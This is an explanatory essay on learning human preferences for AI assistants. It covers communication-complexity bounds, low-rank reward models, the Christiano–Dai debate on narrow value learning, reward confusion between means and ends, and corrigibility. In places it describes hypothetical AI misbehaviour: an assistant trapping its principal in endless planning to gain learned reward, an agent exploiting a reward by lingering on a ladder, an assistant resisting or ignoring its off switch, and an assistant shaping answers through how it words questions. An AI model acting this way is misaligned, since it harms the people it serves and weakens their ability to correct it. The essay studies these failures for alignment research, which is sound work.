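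Language models can shorten the process by drawing on what they already know about people. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), Huang and colleagues placed a language model between each bidder and the auction. The bidder described their preferences in ordinary language, and the model estimated from this what different bundles were worth. In simulated auctions, the best version reached nearly efficient results with a fifth as many questions as a classical learning method. This can work partly because a sentence such as "I only need the camera if I also get a lens" covers thousands of bundles at once. The saving depends on the model interpreting such sentences correctly, and a bidder with unusual preferences may have to correct it more often.

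### Nayebi's bounds for people and AI systems

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, applies communication complexity to alignment. In the paper's model, N agents, some human and some AI, discuss M tasks. Each task has an objective that scores each of D possible states of the world between 0 and 1. The agents have different private information about which state is the true one. They exchange messages until, for each task, their estimates of the expected score differ by at most ε, with a probability of failure below δ.

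Nayebi proved that in some cases any protocol needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M N² log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of tasks doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The bound holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should instead agree on a small set of objectives for AI systems.

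The size of the task space, D, does not appear in this bound. It does appear in the number of messages that Nayebi's own method needs, which is at most on the order of

M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The first term is the amount of communication the agents need to reach a *common prior*, meaning that they all assign the same probabilities to the states before taking their private information into account. If they start with one, this term disappears and the total communication no longer depends on D. That result builds on earlier work by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The assistance game assumes a common prior, since both players know the starting distribution over states and rewards, so it leaves this communication out.

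Even without D, the guarantee can be weak. For one person, one assistant and one task, with ε and δ both at 0.1, the second term is 1.28 million, before multiplying by an unknown constant. The guarantee gives an upper limit, and a real conversation might be much shorter.

Nayebi also proved a lower bound that grows with D, but only for a restricted class of protocols. The agents must start with different priors and reconcile them by a particular method, and each bit may change the probability of a message by only a limited factor. If ν measures how far apart the priors are, the bound is proportional to

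M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))

D can be very large, since 20 yes-or-no facts about the world give about a million states. A protocol outside this class might avoid the dependence on D.

Nayebi calculates that one method for reaching agreement between two agents with limited computing power could take more steps than there are atoms in the universe, even if they share a prior and the standard of agreement is very loose. This is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't show that agreement must take that long. A separate lower bound applies to agents that learn about each other by drawing random samples. If their priors differ only on a one-in-a-million event, they need on the order of a million samples to discover the difference. Nayebi infers that oversight should concentrate on situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. An assistant that already suspects which rare event matters can ask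 about it directly, as Ana's assistant could ask about late parcels before it had ever seen one.

The conclusion about human values depends mostly on the number of separate objectives, M. Communication that grows in proportion to M is not intractable, since a list of a thousand values would require only ten times as much as a list of a hundred. Communication grows exponentially if M does, for example if people need a separate objective for every state of the world. Nayebi's proof also uses objectives and priors chosen to be difficult. If the same few considerations lie behind most of a person's objectives, agreeing on one objective should reduce the communication needed to agree on the others.

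Training can also supply some of the information before an assistant meets its principal. At roughly 16 bits per token, 30 trillion tokens of text contain nearly 500 trillion bits, and much of that text concerns what people want. The lower bound still applies to the information from training and the principal combined, but the principal only has to provide what the assistant couldn't learn from other people, such as how she wants to divide her estate.

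Agreeing on a plan's expected score is also different from choosing a good plan. Two agents can agree on the score and both be wrong, and an assistant can choose the best plan while disagreeing with its principal about how good it is. Nayebi acknowledges that agreement on expected scores isn't always necessary and notes that the model can cover agreement on the best action instead. The N² in the bounds also comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree, including pairs of AI systems. A person with several assistants mainly needs each of them to understand her, and the number of person-assistant pairs grows only in proportion to the number of assistants.

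## Whether people's preferences vary along few dimensions

Even a person whose values take a long time to describe may differ from other people along only a few dimensions. An assistant could then learn those dimensions from a large group and ask her only where she falls on each, which might take a handful of numbers.

### A table of people and answers

People's preferences can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers that a chatbot might give to the same question. Each entry shows how much more the person values the first answer than the second. The *rank* of the table is the number of shared dimensions needed to reproduce it. This invented example uses two dimensions, the detail and the warmth of an answer, with each person's weights in brackets.

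| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra detail in the first answer | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra warmth in the first answer | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Ana (1, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ben (−0.5, 1) | −1 | 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cleo (1, −1) | 2 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

A large table with low rank can be described with far fewer numbers than it has entries. A table of 1,000 people and 10,000 pairs has 10 million entries, but if its rank is 6, about 66,000 numbers can reproduce them all.

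In practice, people make choices instead of stating amounts, and each person sees only a few of the pairs. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, fill in the rest of the table with a *low-rank reward model*. An existing reward model turns a prompt x and an answer y into an *embedding* e(x, y), which is a list of 4,096 numbers. A matrix V, the same for everyone, turns the embedding into K scores, and each person has K weights w:

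reward = e(x, y) · V · w

The probability that the person prefers answer y to answer y′ follows the same rule for imperfect choices as in inverse reinforcement learning, known for two options as the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of y′ − reward of y))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If y is worth 2 more, it is 88 per cent. The method has two stages:

1. Take the recorded choices of many people, and find the V and the personal weights that together make those choices most probable. This means maximising the sum of ln P over all the choices.
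2. When a new person arrives, keep V fixed and find only the weights w that best explain their few answers.

Suppose Dan is a new user, and the assistant assigns equal probability to his having Ana's, Ben's or Cleo's weights. He prefers the first answer in pair 1, the second in pair 2 and the first in pair 3.

| | Probability of Dan's three answers | Updated probability that Dan has these weights | Chance of choosing the first answer in pair 4 |
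|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's weights | 0.147 | 17.6% | 88% |
| Ben's weights | 0.006 | 0.7% | 82% |
| Cleo's weights | 0.683 | 81.7% | 27% |

Before Dan answered, the assistant would have given him a 66 per cent chance of choosing the first answer in pair 4. Now it gives him 38 per cent, although it has never asked him about that pair. Real systems let the weights vary continuously instead of choosing among three known people.

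Three answers still leave a fair chance that Dan is more like Ana. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for reducing each person to a single set of weights with no measure of this uncertainty. Without that measure, an assistant can't calculate the value of asking another question.

### Experiments that favour few dimensions

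Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a single reward model for everyone. The table shows how often each correctly predicted choices that were not in its training data.

| Data | People | One reward for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse tastes | 2,000 simulated | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, similar tastes | 2,000 simulated | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 40 real | 63.7% | 66.5% |
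| PRISM | 1,286 real | 62.5% | 71.0% |

Each simulated person in PersonalLLM is a weighted mixture of ten reward models, so the rank can't be higher than ten. The test shows that the method can find a few dimensions when they exist. PRISM is more informative because it records real choices that 1,500 people from 75 countries made among chatbot answers, often about questions of value. LoRe's result on PRISM later turned out to be unreliable. It had looked remarkable because LoRe had, on average, fewer than four comparisons from each person.

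*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) used the same kind of model and chose each question to reduce uncertainty about a person's weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. On PRISM, using more than six dimensions added little accuracy. However, the method needs different people to judge the same pairs of answers, which never happens in the original PRISM data, so Shenfeld et al. used language models to simulate the participants' missing choices. The six dimensions may therefore describe how language models imitate people.

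The same researchers also learned the weights of 28 volunteers from 15 choices each, then rewrote GPT-4o's answers to suit each person. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the rewritten answers 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 57 to 77 per cent). This is good evidence that the new answers were better, but weaker evidence that people differ. The volunteers didn't compare their rewritten answers with ones written for somebody else, so a change that everyone liked would have produced the same result.

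In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) simulated people who each liked or disliked each of 13 features of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. This allows 8,192 different sets of preferences. The model had to learn useful features from the choices alone. Given ten choices from each of 500 new simulated people, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70 per cent of the time.

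They trained a reward model on everyone's choices without recording who made each choice, then tried to adapt its last layer to each person. The adapted model did no better than the original. This matters for interpreting other studies because a model that learns only what people prefer on average may discard the features on which they disagree.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for dimensions of preference in 550,000 comparisons between answers. They subtracted the embedding of each rejected answer from that of the preferred one, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. Performance levelled off after about 100 of 2,048 directions. They combined the 100 directions to fit particular tastes, such as humour or scientific rigour, using five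 examples of each. With the smaller of two reward models, average accuracy rose from 71 per cent with a single reward to 90 per cent. But 100 random directions reached 85 per cent, so most of the gain came from having many directions to combine. Because they pooled the comparisons without identifying who had made them, their 100 directions describe how preferred answers differ from rejected ones rather than how people differ from one another.

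If preferences have low rank, an assistant needs much less data. In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) predict a person's rewards from traits such as age and education, using a matrix that links those traits to the features of answers. In one of their simulations, the matrix had 20 rows and 29 columns, or 580 unknown numbers, but only 138 were independent because its rank was 3. For n comparisons, their upper bound on lost reward falls by roughly half, from about √(580/n) to √(147/n), ignoring constants. The advantage shrank as they raised the rank from 1 to 5. They constructed the low-rank matrix themselves, even in their test on PersonalLLM, so their results show how useful low rank would be but not whether people's preferences have it.

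### When personal weights add nothing

The most direct test on real people gave a negative result. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

w = w̄ + δ

Setting δ to zero leaves one reward function for the whole population, so the change in accuracy shows what the personal part contributes. The method allows negative weights, unlike LoRe, so one person can reward what another penalises.

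They applied it to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by 15,000 people in five countries. From Community Alignment they used 200 English-speaking participants, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared part raised accuracy on Community Alignment by 3 percentage points over the original reward model, to about 67 per cent. The personal parts changed it by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. Removing the penalty that kept the personal parts small made no difference, and neither did keeping only people with at least 200 comparisons. On PRISM, a person's own fitted direction predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen stranger's direction did.

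Eldagla and colleagues also fitted the model to 140 people in Community Alignment and tried to place 60 new ones.

| Answers from each new person | Shared weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With five answers, the personal weights mostly fitted noise, and an assistant would have done slightly better by treating every new principal as an average person.

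A method that couldn't detect personal differences would produce the same numbers, so the researchers tested it on differences they had planted. Among 60 simulated people with conflicting tastes, a person's own direction was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another person's. The researchers also altered the real PRISM embeddings so that two groups wanted opposite things, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent with only 15 comparisons per person.

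These controls rule out the simplest explanation, that the method can't find personal differences at all. But the embedding may have lost the features on which people disagree, in which case no choice of weights could recover them. Both controls leave this possibility open because the researchers planted the differences in the embedding itself. The embedding came from a reward model trained to give a single score, and Barreto and colleagues' failed adaptation suggests that such a model can lose these features. Eldagla and colleagues accept that real preferences may be weaker than the planted ones or encoded differently, and they tested only one reward model.

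Eldagla and colleagues also report an error in LoRe's released code. The program stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could recognise the rejected answer by its punctuation. In their reruns, correcting this lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98 to about 59 per cent, no better than the original reward model. Private correspondence with the LoRe team indicated that the bug had affected the published figures. The published accuracy on PRISM was 71 per cent, not 98, so how much the bug affected it is unclear, but the result is no longer good evidence that preferences vary along few dimensions. Eldagla and colleagues didn't rerun the tests on PersonalLLM or the Reddit summaries.

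### How much there is to personalise

Personal weights can help only if people disagree about the options in front of them. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much disagreement each of three datasets contained, then compared eight methods on them.

| Data | People | Pairs on which anyone disagreed | Pairs on which at least 30% disagreed with the majority |
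|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 5 real | 49% | 27% |

Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, whose designers had given the simulated people opposite tastes. On the Reddit summaries, nearly all the methods did equally well, including a single reward model for everyone. A majority vote matched each annotator's choices 81 to 87 per cent of the time. Dong and colleagues think people are unlikely to be more than about 90 per cent consistent with themselves, so the personalised methods had little room to improve on the majority vote.

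A shared reward can work well on average and still serve some people badly. One of the eight simulated people in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33 per cent of the time. The single reward model served this person badly, while a separate model trained only on their choices worked well. However, on the two simulated datasets, adapting to individuals lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20 per cent.

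The strongest evidence that preferences vary along a few personal dimensions therefore comes from populations that researchers designed to vary that way. For real people, the gains from modeling such dimensions are small, absent or open to another explanation. This doesn't show that people want nearly the same things, because the people in these datasets mostly chose between two competent pieces of writing.

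### Why low rank doesn't mean simple values

If future experiments found that six weights were enough to predict everyone's choices, the bound for a fixed number of features would limit how much a principal has to say about herself, but her values might still be complex.

Rank measures how people differ, not how complicated their shared values are. In the holiday problem, it could take a million bits to describe which of about a million plans Ana would accept. If everyone accepted the same plans, every row of the table would be identical and its rank would be 1. The assistant could then learn the list from other people without Ana telling it anything, but it would still need the whole list to plan her holiday.

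Shared values can also be missing from the table. For example, if no answer in the data makes serious injury more likely, the table won't reflect people's wish to avoid it. The shared part that the data do reveal may take a lot of information to describe. In the model of Eldagla and colleagues, it is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and those dimensions have meaning only through a language model with 8 billion parameters. With six dimensions, V alone would contain 24,576 numbers.

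That direction is also hard to interpret as a description of what people value. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people into two halves, the halves' directions had a cosine of only 0.37, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet each direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as the other half's own direction did. Quite different reward functions therefore fitted the same comparisons, and they might give different rankings of options unlike those in the data. The directions from PRISM and Community Alignment had a cosine of 0.03. On Community Alignment, the PRISM direction predicted 60 per cent of choices correctly, against 71 per cent for the dataset's own direction and 64 per cent for the original reward model.

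### Rank depends on what people compare

A table of people's preferences can show only how they differ on the questions in its columns. If a thousand people compare answers that differ only in detail and warmth, the table will have a rank of at most 2, whatever else those people care about. Adding a column about whether a delivery drone may film the neighbours' gardens may raise the rank to 3, and a column about who should inherit a house may raise it again. Two people could have the same preferences among all the polite answers a chatbot can write and still want very different wills.

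Rare differences are easy to miss even when the table includes them. Suppose one comparison in a thousand depends on a separate dimension, and a model without that dimension can only guess in those cases. Its overall accuracy would be at most 0.05 percentage points lower than if it predicted them all correctly, which is less than the 0.19-point margin of error in the Community Alignment result. A study of average accuracy could therefore miss a dimension that determines whether someone wants life support.

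Accuracy is an imprecise measure of the number of dimensions in other ways too. Eldagla and colleagues built their simulated people from ten concepts, but a single direction, weighted positively for some people and negatively for others, predicted 89 per cent of their choices. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it needed two directions to do as well. The number of dimensions a researcher finds therefore depends partly on the model's constraints.

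Large tables may also have low rank for reasons that have little to do with people. Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, study tables in which each entry is a smooth function of hidden traits of its row and column. They show that, under certain conditions, the rank needed to approximate every entry to a fixed accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, "no matter how many genres or topics generate the data". They warn researchers against using a few meaningful traits to explain low rank after the fact.

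One of their simpler arguments shows that rank can overstate the number of traits as well. Suppose each person has one trait a and each option has one property b, both between −1 and 1, and the person values the option at e^(ab). This can be written as

1 + ab + (ab)²/2 + (ab)³/6 + (ab)⁴/24 + …

The first five terms together give every entry in the table to within 0.01, and each term adds one dimension. So a researcher might report five dimensions of preference in people who differ in only one trait.

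This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain every small rank. For an arbitrary table with a million rows and a million columns, Udell and Townsend's general bound allows a rank of about 104,000 if each entry may be off by up to a tenth of the table's *spectral norm* (a measure of its overall size). That bound is too loose to explain a small rank in a table with 1,500 people. If six dimensions did capture that many people's choices, the explanation would have to be more specific, such as the kind of people or answers involved.

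### Data that would give a better test

A better study would ask the same people about ordinary options and about unfamiliar, high-stakes or long-range ones. The questions could include what to cook on a weeknight, whether to accept a risky operation, how to divide an estate, and how much to give up now for people living a century from now. Researchers would estimate the shared dimensions and each person's weights from the ordinary choices, then test how well these predicted the other choices.

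Comparing a person's own weights with a stranger's would be especially useful. If Ana's weights from her dinners and deliveries predicted her decisions about her estate better than Ben's weights did, the assistant would have learned something about her that carried over to a new subject. If every new subject required new weights, years of booking her dinners would hardly help the assistant write her will, and the rank would grow with the assistant's options.

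The study would need many people to judge the same pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues found that most available datasets lack this overlap. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on prediction error that falls to zero as the number of raters grows, but not as the same raters answer more questions. Repeating some questions would show how consistent each person is, and so how much of their behaviour any model could predict. Researchers should also report errors by subject and by stakes, since an average would hide how well the model predicts the decisions that matter most.

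Answers to such questions might differ from what people would do. Someone who has never faced a serious operation may not know how she would choose, and reading two chatbot answers about inheritance is different from deciding what her own children will get. Records of real decisions would be better evidence, but people make few such decisions and rarely choose from the same options.

Even perfect records would be of limited use for options that no one has ever had, such as having one's mind copied, because an assistant learns the shared dimensions from other people's choices. If preferences about copying vary along a new dimension, the assistant can't learn it from other people before the person it's helping has to decide.

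## Whether local preferences are enough for a highly capable assistant

An assistant helping with something nobody has done before could try to learn what the person it works for ultimately wants, or it could learn only her *local preferences*: what she is trying to do now, which methods she prefers, and when she wants to be consulted. Paul Christiano argued for the local approach in 2015, in the essay that distinguished narrow from ambitious value learning.

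### Christiano's case

Christiano's main worry about ambitious learning was that people can't supply what it requires. An assistant would have to know how a person weighs her own welfare against other people's, and most people answer even simple questions about this inconsistently. It would also have to extend her values to questions far from ordinary life, such as which kinds of creature deserve concern. Christiano doubted that a person always wants a single thing in such cases, and he didn't see how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. Narrow learning requires less of the assistant, which should do at least as well as the person would have done and improve on her choices in ways she would reliably count as improvements.

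He raised the main doubt himself. A sufficiently clever machine could make far better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans. He said it wasn't clear that anything short of the ambitious approach could solve that problem. But he thought narrow learning would go further than it first appears to:

- **Instrumental goals.** Ana may not know what she wants for the next century, but she knows she wants to stay in control of her assistant, have resources and understand her situation better. The assistant can pursue these goals with all its ingenuity and keep asking her questions as circumstances change.
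- **Better deliberation.** The assistant can correct errors in her thinking that she would count as errors whatever her values, such as a forgotten document or a slip in arithmetic. With more time and good advisers, she can then work out her distant goals herself.
- **Bootstrapping.** A person with good assistants can make very sophisticated plans, so it may be enough for each assistant to help with her short-term goals.

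The argument about deliberation assumes that people think well when they can decide how to think. But sometimes they may think well only because they can't do everything they want. For example, someone might wish to make himself permanently certain that God exists, and later be glad that he couldn't. An assistant that granted the wish would take away his chance to reconsider.

### Wei Dai's objection

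Wei Dai asked how an assistant could pursue a goal such as "acquire resources" without knowing what the resources were for. It could learn how much its principal values each resource in the circumstances it has seen, but these valuations go out of date when circumstances change. If the dollar collapsed, an assistant that had learned only that she wants dollars might sell everything she owned to get more of them. A better assistant would understand resources in general and work out what each is worth in a new situation. Dai doubted it could do this without at least a rough idea of how she would ultimately use them.

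He thought the same problem affected the usual advice to keep options open when in doubt. Knowing which options to keep seems simple to someone who knows a person's ultimate goals, just as a multiplication table seems simple to someone who understands multiplication. Without that understanding, every entry is a separate fact to learn.

Rohin Shah, who defended narrow learning in this exchange, accepted part of the objection. He expected the assistant to learn something about people's ultimate values, for instance that they don't want to die and probably prefer happiness to suffering. The assistant would use this knowledge to interpret their nearer goals, but couldn't turn it into a function to maximise. In the same way, a good human assistant understands what an employer is ultimately trying to achieve without taking over the whole project. That left the question of how much the assistant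 has to know about ultimate values.

### What counts as a short-term preference

Dai continued the argument in 2019, in the comments on Christiano's *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*. He argued that an assistant that respects its principal's short-term preferences must also respect her mistakes, so it will do worse than a system that plans directly for long-term goals. Christiano replied that he meant preferences more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than "start a car company". Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier examples had been much narrower, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano was using a narrow meaning to argue that the assistant was safe and a broad one to argue that it could compete.

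In response, Christiano gave narrow learning a smaller role, as one possible step in *iterated distillation and amplification*, a training method in which a person works with AI systems to make better decisions than she could alone, and a new system learns from the results. A narrow learner wouldn't be meant to outperform the person overseeing it, and he agreed that on its own it probably couldn't be both safe and competitive. The system people eventually used would learn from a smarter system, with as much information about the usefulness of resources as any rival.

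Christiano also explained that he meant preferences *on reflection*, which are roughly what a person would want if she thought carefully. She may be unable to tell whether she still controls a complicated system, so respecting her wish to be in control must mean more than making her feel in control. Abram Demski, another commenter, worried that an assistant serving short-term preferences would give people junk food, since they like the taste and avoid it only for long-term reasons. Christiano answered that people judge near-term events partly by their later consequences.

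This deals with the junk food case, but it also means that an accurate short-term preference already contains a summary of long-term values. In terms of the planning formulas, such a preference is closer to V, the total value a person can expect from some point onwards, than to R, the reward at a single step.

Dai then asked what would happen if the person didn't realise that a resource was valuable. Christiano replied that if she expected her rivals' resources to be more useful than her own, her assistant would serve her better by doing what the rivals did. Dai's answer, the last comment in the exchange, was an analogy. Someone playing chess against a superhuman program may know that it is getting better positions and still have no idea how to stop it. Her only hope is to have her own program choose every move, with the aim of winning and without regard to her opinions about how to win.

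Christiano's argument is most convincing when the next step would be the same for almost any ultimate goal. Ana's assistant can protect her savings from fraud without knowing how she will spend them. Dai's argument is most convincing when the next step depends on the goal. In chess, for example, valuing a queen at about nine pawns is a useful local preference, but a player who knew only the values of the pieces, and not that the aim was checkmate, would never sacrifice a queen to win.

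### Means mistaken for ends

If short-term preferences summarise long-term ones, an assistant may mistake the short-term preferences for goals in themselves. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, in which case an assistant should cook them more often, or may only want to be healthy, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible outcome.

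Their main example has three states, illustrated here with Ana's holidays: an ordinary day, a day of planning and a trip. On an ordinary day, there is a 1 in 100 chance that she can start planning a trip the next day. A day of planning is worth −1 to her. Her assistant can then send her on the trip, which lasts a day and is worth 100, or make her plan for another day. After the trip, ordinary days resume. Suppose the assistant has learned the right reward for everything except planning, which it values at 5.

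| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0 | 0 |
| Day of planning | −1 | 5 |
| Trip | 100 | 100 |
| Daily average if she plans for a day, then travels | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Daily average if she never stops planning | −1 | 5 |

A full cycle with a trip takes 102 days on average, so the true average reward is 99/102 = 0.97 per day. But the assistant gets a higher learned reward by keeping Ana planning forever. It would still do this if it valued planning at only 1, an error of 2 on a scale that runs to 100.

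Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion with a number β between 0 and 1. Apart from its scale and an added constant, the learned reward is

(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward of a state and V is its long-run value under the best policy. They proved that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the assistant chooses endless planning if the trip is valuable enough and the chances to plan one are rare enough. If β is 0.1, it is sufficient for the trip to be worth more than 900 and for the daily chance to be below 1 in 30.

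Standard reward learning can produce this confusion. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge only what happens in each clip, but they may also judge where it leads. If they compare single steps this way, the learned reward is V plus a constant. A day of planning then scores 97.1 more than an ordinary day and the trip scores 99.0 more, so the assistant again never lets Ana leave. Potential shaping avoids this because staying in a promising state earns almost no bonus.

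This can go wrong only if a person can rarely reach the goal and the assistant can prolong or repeat a step towards it. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward played the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where it climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues imagine a program that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion for one minute, then for longer. If the program earns reward for each one-minute success, it may never move on to longer periods, and a cured patient would stop using it. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that rewards learned in practice won't be exact mixtures of r and V.

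The assistant goes wrong because it adds up V over many days. If it used V only to choose the next step, it would send Ana on the trip (99.0) instead of having her plan for another day (97.1). This supports Christiano's preference for judging actions one at a time. But Dai's objection still applies, because V is correct only for the circumstances it describes. If travel became impossible, planning would be worthless, and the assistant could work this out only if it knew that Ana had been planning for the sake of the trip.

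### Asking when a deeper value matters

An assistant may not need to know Ana's deeper values in advance if it can ask about them when they become relevant. But it has to notice that they are relevant, and it can't do that if they concern a feature missing from its model.

The worth of something familiar can also change. Shah thought that people's priorities would usually shift gradually, so an assistant could carry on for a while and preserve options when unsure. This seems reasonable for changing tastes, but less so for a currency that collapses while the principal is asleep. Language models have an advantage over the assistants in the formal models because they have read about a huge range of things people care about. A language model might ask Ana about her neighbours' privacy even if she had never mentioned it. This reading is less useful for values that become relevant only because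 of a new technology.

The principal also has to understand the options. Shah warned that some contradictions in people's preferences may be too hard for them to resolve correctly, even if an assistant explains them. In that case, the assistant could take only actions that are acceptable under every way of resolving them. Shah thought this might be enough to keep people safe, but that they would make little progress once the world had become very different.

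Christiano's answer is to have other AI systems help the person evaluate a plan. She might then judge it well without understanding all the reasons for it. However, a summary of a very complicated plan has to leave out almost everything. To decide which consequences she would want to hear about, the systems that write the summary need to know something about her values before she gives her verdict.

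Even if she understands the options perfectly, she may not have a preference until somebody asks. Psychologists call preferences that people form while answering *constructed preferences*. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets like this:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% ($4) | 1% ($1) | $3.95 |
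| Riskier bet | 33% ($16) | 67% ($2) | $3.94 |

Many people said they would rather play the safer bet, but asked for more money to give up the riskier one. An assistant could get either answer by choosing how to ask. The value-of-information formulas assume that the principal's values exist before the assistant asks about them. If the wording of the question helps create the answer, then by choosing the wording, the assistant partly decides what it will later count as success.

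People's answers aren't completely arbitrary. In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would pay a price based on the last digits of their social security numbers. Students with higher digits then offered more for the same bottle of wine, but nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines. People may therefore be fairly consistent when they compare similar things, and much less so when they trade one kind of thing for another, which is what Dai's objection is about.

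Other preferences rest on long-held commitments. A woman who has always meant to keep the farm in the family will probably say so no matter how her assistant asks about her will. The assistant can look for such commitments, ask the same question in several ways, and treat conflicting answers as a sign that she hasn't made up her mind. If she has no view on whether a copy of her mind would be her, the assistant can give her information and time to think. Ambitious learning has no advantage in that case, because even a complete model of her present values wouldn't contain an answer.

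### Correction in place of knowledge

Developers could accept that an assistant will get some values wrong and focus on making sure people can correct it. A *corrigible* assistant lets people change it or switch it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and tells them when its safety measures fail. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility an AI system's only goal. An assistant that also had another goal, such as maximising profits, would have a reason to resist being switched off. An assistant with the proposed design would want only to empower its principal to guide and correct it, and would do other work because she asked.

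Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the difference between power and satisfaction with a queen whose servants bring her food. Pizza is worth 80 to her, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders pizza 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. If the servants always bring what she orders, her meals are worth 70 on average. If her orders came from random tastes instead, her meals would be worth 13.3 on average. Her power is the difference, about 57. If the servants read her body language and always bring pizza, whatever she orders, her meals are worth 80, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference.

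A corrigible assistant needs to know less about its principal's values than one that acts on its own view of them, as Potham and Harms show with several examples:

- Told to maximise a company's profits, it asks about the timescale, the acceptable methods and whether to report possible harm to others.
- If it finds the refrigerator door open, it closes the door and tells the principal. She can warm the food later if she wanted it warm, but she can't make spoiled food fresh again.
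- Told to throw away everything in the pantry, it does so. Giving the usable tins to a food bank would count as a failure, because the assistant would be pursuing a goal of its own.

The assistant still needs to know something about its principal's values. Almost every action changes the world irreversibly in some way, so it has to recognise which changes she might mind, such as food spoiling. It also has to judge which questions about profit are worth her time.

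An assistant needs more knowledge to obey the ban on manipulation. Harms proposed a formula that rewarded an agent for increasing its principal's power and penalised it for any change in her values. Harms acknowledged that this would discourage the agent from even discussing the history of philosophy with her. To distinguish teaching from manipulation, the agent would have to know which changes she would welcome. Harms accepted that an agent using this formula would need at least a rough understanding of human values, but still thought corrigibility would spare developers from working out those values beforehand. Harms later withdrew the formula after finding that an agent could score well by making the world terrible whenever the principal's orders matched her true values.

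Corrigibility might still be a safer target than human values, because people may be able to repair a system that is nearly corrigible. Harms has become less confident about this too, since the repair might require a completely different system. There is also little experimental evidence. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms said almost nobody had tested corrigibility as a sole goal.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi keeps a separate reward for the task but ranks it below four safety goals: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth and having little impact on the world. No amount of success at the task can make up for a loss on any of these. Nayebi proves that the design is corrigible in a formal game about an off switch. The design still needs a task reward, so such an assistant would need to learn what its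 principal wants in order to be useful.

Corrigibility can also conflict with preferences on reflection. In the 2019 exchange, Dai pointed out that an assistant might ignore the off switch if it concluded that its principal, on reflection, would want it to keep running. Christiano replied that corrigibility differs from serving such preferences, and that it may be wise to enforce corrigibility even when reflection would favour something else. The assistant would then obey the switch even if its model of the principal's values was wrong. But the principal can only correct mistakes she notices, and correction is of limited use once the damage is permanent.

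### Where the two sides disagree

Christiano and Dai both expect a highly capable assistant to face new situations in which it must estimate how useful a resource or position would be to its principal. They disagree about how much it must know about her ultimate values to estimate this well. Christiano thinks a good understanding of the world and of what she would want next can be enough, because most early steps serve almost any goal and she can decide on the rest later. Dai thinks the estimate may depend so heavily on her ultimate goals that an assistant without a good model of them would lose to systems with precisely defined goals.

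The dispute is therefore about choices that the assistant must make before its principal can give a useful answer, that it can't reverse, and that should depend on her ultimate values. Local preferences are enough if such choices are rare or unimportant, but a highly capable assistant that often has to make them when the stakes are high needs something much closer to a full model of her values.
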